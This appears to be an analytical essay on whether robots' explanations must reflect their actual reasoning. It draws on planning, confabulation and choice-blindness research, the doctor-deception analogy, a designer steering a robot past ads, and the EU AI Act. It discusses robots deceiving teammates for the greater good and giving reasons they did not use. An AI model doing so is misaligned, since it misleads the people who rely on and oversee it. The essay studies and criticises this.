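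Some listeners also ask for the robot's actual reasoning. Someone who asks "Why are you going that way?" may be asking about the building, and a true statement about the building is a fair answer. But "How did you work that out?" is a question about the robot, and answering it with a reason the robot didn't use is dishonest, even if the reason is true. This argument doesn't require every message to reflect the robot's actual reasoning, but the robot must have an honest answer ready when someone asks.

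*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) argues that robots should record their decisions while they plan and act, so that they can answer questions in a debriefing. A robot should be able to say which alternatives it considered, why it chose one of them, what it expected from each, and how events departed from the plan. The paper compares these records to think-aloud protocols, in which people say what they are thinking while they solve a problem. People who try to recall their thinking afterwards forget some of it and invent some, so a record made at the time is valuable.

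Langley and colleagues also suggest judging explanations partly by whether they help people predict what the robot will do in new situations. This is not quite the same as testing fidelity, because an explanation can pass even if it gives a reason the robot didn't use. Someone told that the two blocks are not connected will correctly predict that the robot will take the detour again tomorrow if the rubble is still there. They will be wrong only when the prediction depends on how the robot plans, for example if they expect it to obey an instruction about areas.

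### A short answer can still be faithful

A robot can give a useful explanation even if every reason it cites must come from its actual reasoning, because it doesn't have to cite all of that reasoning. Most people can't read search records, and Sakai and Nagai warn that a robot that explained all its actions in full would give users far more than they could take in. Langley himself asks for no more detail than the listener needs to understand the decision.

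Arnold and colleagues show how this can work with the shopping robot that Kasenberg and colleagues also tested, which has to choose between glasses and a watch. It has two rules: leave the shop with as many items as possible, and never leave with an item it has not bought. Each rule has a priority, and one breach of a higher-priority rule outweighs any number of breaches of a lower one. Rules with the same priority also have weights. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of two such rules, the robot prefers *k*₁ breaches of the first to *k*₂ breaches of the second when:

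*k*₁*w*₁ < *k*₂*w*₂

The rule against stealing has priority 1 and the rule about collecting items has priority 0, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves the watch. If someone asks why it did not take everything, it says that taking everything would have broken more important rules. If asked further, it says what it would have done instead (taken both items and paid for one) and which rule that would have broken.

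Arnold and colleagues describe these first answers as accurate but imprecise. The explanation is faithful about the rules and their priorities, because the robot plans with the same rules that it states. However, the program can construct the alternative after someone asks, much as Fox and colleagues computed their 63-unit plan, so the robot may never have made that comparison while planning. A sensible standard would therefore require that the robot planned with the facts and rules its explanation cites, but allow comparisons that a program makes later.

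In the damaged building, the robot could also give a short answer of this kind, such as "Rubble blocks every shorter route." This sums up facts the planner used and is no longer than the remark about the two blocks. But if the planner stops at the first route it finds, the robot can't honestly say this without checking further. The remark about the blocks may also be more useful, because the teammate learns from it that nobody can cross the upper part, which matters for the teammate's own route.

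Some robots have no readable rules or facts to report. Langley accepts that machines should therefore decide in ways people can follow, and says that opaque policies learned from large training sets will not suffice. Arnold and colleagues say that some robots may be unsuitable for busy social settings, at least without a human nearby who can speak with more authority about what the robot can do. So a strict fidelity requirement also restricts which robots people can use. This could be a serious drawback if an opaque robot is safer or better at its job. A less restrictive rule would let such a robot state facts about the building but forbid it to present them as its reasons.

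### Simplifying the building and simplifying the robot

Good explanations leave things out, and some are not strictly true. A physics teacher may ignore air resistance when explaining how a stone falls, and nobody calls this a lie. The remark about the two blocks seems no worse, since it is accurate and only leaves out where the rubble is.

The comparison works as long as the remark is about the building. The teacher keeps gravity, which explains most of the stone's fall, and can say what the simplification leaves out. Similarly, the remark keeps what rules out the upper routes. But the teacher doesn't claim to describe anyone's reasoning. A robot that presents the remark as its own reasoning is replacing that reasoning more than simplifying it.

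Arnold and colleagues use a standard example from the philosophy of science to distinguish inference from explanation. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Anyone can work out either length from the other, but only the height explains the shadow. Similarly, someone who knows that the blocks are not connected can infer that a good planner will take the detour, but that inference does not show that the robot reached its plan that way.

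Still, the missing connection differs from the shadow, because the rubble and walls together produce it, and the rubble also shaped the plan. The remark is therefore much closer to the real reason than the jaywalker is in the faulty-sensor case, where removing the jaywalker would have changed nothing. Arnold and colleagues would probably still object, because they want robots to report how their own representations led to an action, and this planner has no representation of areas. But they mainly criticize approximate interpretations of opaque systems, which can be wrong about what those systems did, whereas the remark about the blocks is exactly right about the map.

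### People misreport their own reasons

Requiring faithful explanations also holds robots to a standard that people often fail to meet. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments on people's reports about their own thinking and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to it. When people explain a response, they often rely on general ideas about what would plausibly cause it. In one of these experiments, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views and changed their minds. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had already held their new opinion.

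The best-known example is a study in which shoppers chose between four items of clothing. According to *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation (giving an invented answer without meaning to deceive), the shoppers strongly favoured the item furthest to the right but did not mention position when they explained their choices. Some chose between identical pairs of stockings, so any difference in quality they cited was imaginary. Others chose between different nightgowns, which is closer to the robot's case. A shopper might have chosen a gown because it was on the right, even if it really was the softest.

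In choice-blindness experiments, people choose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs before asking why. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* notes that participants in the first such study reported the swap in only 13% of the manipulated trials. In most of the others, they appeared to accept the wrong face as their choice and gave reasons for it. Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, report that people confabulated confidently when the internal basis for a decision was weak.

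Still, people are sometimes right about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson accept that this happens when the real influence is noticeable and a plausible cause, although they credit it to a correct theory about causes and not to introspection. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper could know what she considered without knowing that an item's position had influenced her. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* reports pupil and behavioural evidence that people covertly detect swaps.

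A planning record can have the same gap. It may list every position the planner examined but not why the planner tried the lower part of the building first. Human error is a weaker argument here, though, because people misreport their reasons without knowing it, whereas a designer who has the robot give a reason it didn't use knows what the robot did and can have it say so.

### Whether a stated reason binds the robot

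One reply to the comparison with people is that the reasons people give can also affect what they do later. When a colleague says that she avoids the upper floor because it is unsafe, others can object if she sends them there the next day, and she will probably feel some pressure to be consistent. So even a reason that she made up on the spot can become one that she acts on.

Some indirect evidence supports this. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* mentions reports that swapped choices changed people's preferences and voting intentions. These studies concern choices and attitudes, so they don't show that people keep to the reasons they give.

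What a robot says normally has no effect on how it behaves later. If it says it avoids crowded corridors, the same planner will still choose tomorrow's route, and that planner may ignore crowding. Arnold and colleagues point out that an explanation carries implicit commitments about what a robot will do next. In their shopping program, these commitments hold because the planner uses the rules the robot states. Users can add a rule by telling the robot what it must not do. They can also ask what it would have done under different rules, and then tell it to adopt those rules.

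A designer could similarly require other robots to act on their explanations. For example, after the robot gives the remark about the blocks, its next round of planning could include a check of which areas connect. But requiring a robot to act on a reason it made up could make its plans worse. A robot that explained a detour by saying it avoids rubble might later refuse a short route past a harmless pile.

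The reply is therefore strongest against unused reasons that describe the robot's habits or preferences. A listener can rely more on a fact about the building, because it stays true until the building changes, whatever the robot does.

### What the comparison with doctors supports

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare robots that mislead their teammates for the greater good with doctors who keep the truth from patients. A Hippocratic text advises doctors to conceal most things from the patient, and the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that patients have no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. The justification is that the doctor knows more and wants the patient to recover. The same argument could apply to a robot with better sensors than its teammate.

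Consent is a problem for this comparison, because patients who do not know the truth cannot properly agree to a treatment. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite two English court cases. In 1767, a patient sued his surgeons for rebreaking his leg without his consent. In Chester v Afshar (2004), a patient won her case because her surgeon had not told her about a 1–2% risk of paralysis. She did not have to prove that, if warned, she would never have had the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt that it would make sense for users to consent to a robot deceiving them.

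In the 2004 case, the missing information mattered to a decision that was the patient's to make. This suggests a useful rule for robots, which is to tell people how they planned when it matters to a decision those people have to make. A teammate deciding only whether to wait for the robot does not need to know how it planned, but one about to give it an instruction about areas does. People can also consent more easily to summaries than to lies. Before a mission, a team can agree that the robot will give brief facts about the building, that these may not reflect how it planned, and that anyone can ask for more.

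Placebos, treatments that a doctor knows have no clinical effect, depend on trust, so they stop working as people learn about the practice. The philosopher Sissela Bok calls this cumulative harm, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati think it counts against deception by robots, which will often work with the same people for a long time. The remark about the two blocks is less vulnerable to this problem, because a teammate who learns that the robot never used it can still see from the updated map that it is true.

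The comparison also assumes that the relationship will end. In the account that Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite, patients accept a dependent role because they expect to recover and regain their independence. A worker who uses a robot every day has no similar point at which the dependence ends.

### When the real reason hides someone else's

A robot can report its reasoning faithfully and still mislead, because someone else may have arranged the situation it reasons about. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, imagine a designer who wants a robot's operator to see advertisements. The designer turns the robot to face left and places boxes that make the middle route too narrow, so the robot's best route goes past the ads. The robot explains its route by saying that it is wide and the gap is narrow. This explanation is true and reflects the robot's reasoning, but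 it omits why the gap is narrow.

They propose a second explanation, which is about the designer. It shows that every optimal plan in the current setting serves the designer's goal. It then names something the designer controls that, if different, would have allowed an optimal plan that did not serve that goal. They expect this explanation to come from a separate program that works for the user, because designers may want to hide this information.

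The researchers tested the idea with 120 people in three equal groups. In each of six scenes, a robot recommended a route with ads, and participants could accept it or choose another. Pay was fixed and each ad took a few extra seconds, so the researchers assumed people would want to avoid the ads. In scenes with two routes, people who heard only the robot's reason chose the ad-free route 56% of the time, compared with 18% for those who also heard about the designer's aim. Those who heard both also trusted the designer more, averaging 0.77 compared with 0.71.

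Some participants seem to have taken the designer's aim as an instruction. One wrote that the designer wanted the robot to pass the ads, "so that was the choice to make". This shows that people can respond to a disclosure in unintended ways. It doesn't show that disclosure harmed them, because the ads were a minor inconvenience and the robot still reached its goal safely. The researchers cite other work in which explanations led people to trust a system too much or accept decisions against their own interests, but their own experiment did not test such misuse.

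Similarly, suppose the robot in the damaged building could climb over the smallest pile of rubble, but its manufacturer had marked all rubble as impassable to save on repairs. "Rubble blocks every shorter route" would faithfully report the robot's model, but the team would not learn that a company policy had ruled out one of those routes.

### What standards and the law ask for

IEEE 7001-2021, an engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. This fits the idea that different people need different accounts of the same plan. The standard is voluntary, so it binds a manufacturer only if a contract or a regulator requires it.

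Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. The system must fall within one of the areas listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but later amendments may have changed the timetable for high-risk systems.

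A robot's choice of corridor would rarely qualify. A system that decided which victims to treat first might, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage. Even then, the organisation, not the robot, has the duty to explain, and the article does not require a record of the computation. But an organisation that cited a reason the system had not used would be giving a poor account of the system's role.

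### What to tell four listeners

The listeners below could all ask about the same 14-move detour, but they have different decisions to make.

| Listener | Explanation that serves | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate in a hurry | A short true statement, used or unused | Before the mission, that the robot may give summaries |
| A regular user | Facts the planner used, with more detail on request | That a summary is not how the robot planned, if that is the case |
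| An engineer | The search log and the facts used | Which parts a program added afterwards |
| An accident investigator | The search log, saved at the time | The full record, including what the robot told people |

The teammate in a hurry needs to know whether to wait for the robot or search elsewhere. "The left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part" is enough, and so is "Rubble blocks every shorter route" if the planner can guarantee it. The robot should state either one as a fact about the building, without adding "I noticed". It should not say that the left door is blocked, because a victim could be lying just behind it. A satisfied teammate won't catch a false message, so the robot should check each message against its map before sending it.

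How the robot plans matters more to a regular user, who forms expectations about it and gives it instructions. The robot should normally cite the rubble. If it uses the remark about the blocks instead, it can add, "This summarises the plan; it is not how I computed it." It would help to say what the robot did do, for example, "I checked positions on my map one at a time," so that the user doesn't have to guess. Users would soon tire of hearing this with every explanation, so the robot could say it the first few times and then on request. The designer should test the wording, because users may misread it, as some of Caglar and colleagues' participants misread the designer's aim.

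An engineer needs the search log, the robot's model and a way to change a fact in the model and rerun the planner. The remark about the blocks can still help the engineer decide which part of a long log to read first. It should be labeled as the output of another program, or the engineer may waste time looking for a connectivity check that does not exist.

The accident investigator needs the record most of all. Suppose a wall collapsed on the detour and injured the teammate. The investigator would want the robot's map as it was at the time, the sensor readings behind it, the search log, the software version and any limits the manufacturer had set. The record should also include the messages the robot sent, since they show what the teammate had been told. An explanation that is true but played no part in the robot's planning could mislead the investigator. If a sensor fault had filled the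 upper part of the map with imaginary obstacles, and real rubble happened to lie there too, the remark about the blocks would be true but could draw attention away from the fault.

For some robots, nobody knows whether the reason they give influenced what they did. This can be true of models that write out their reasoning before they move. Such a robot cannot honestly claim that it decided for that reason, or that it didn't. It can still tell its teammate that the two blocks are not connected and, if asked, say that it cannot tell whether this is why it took the detour.
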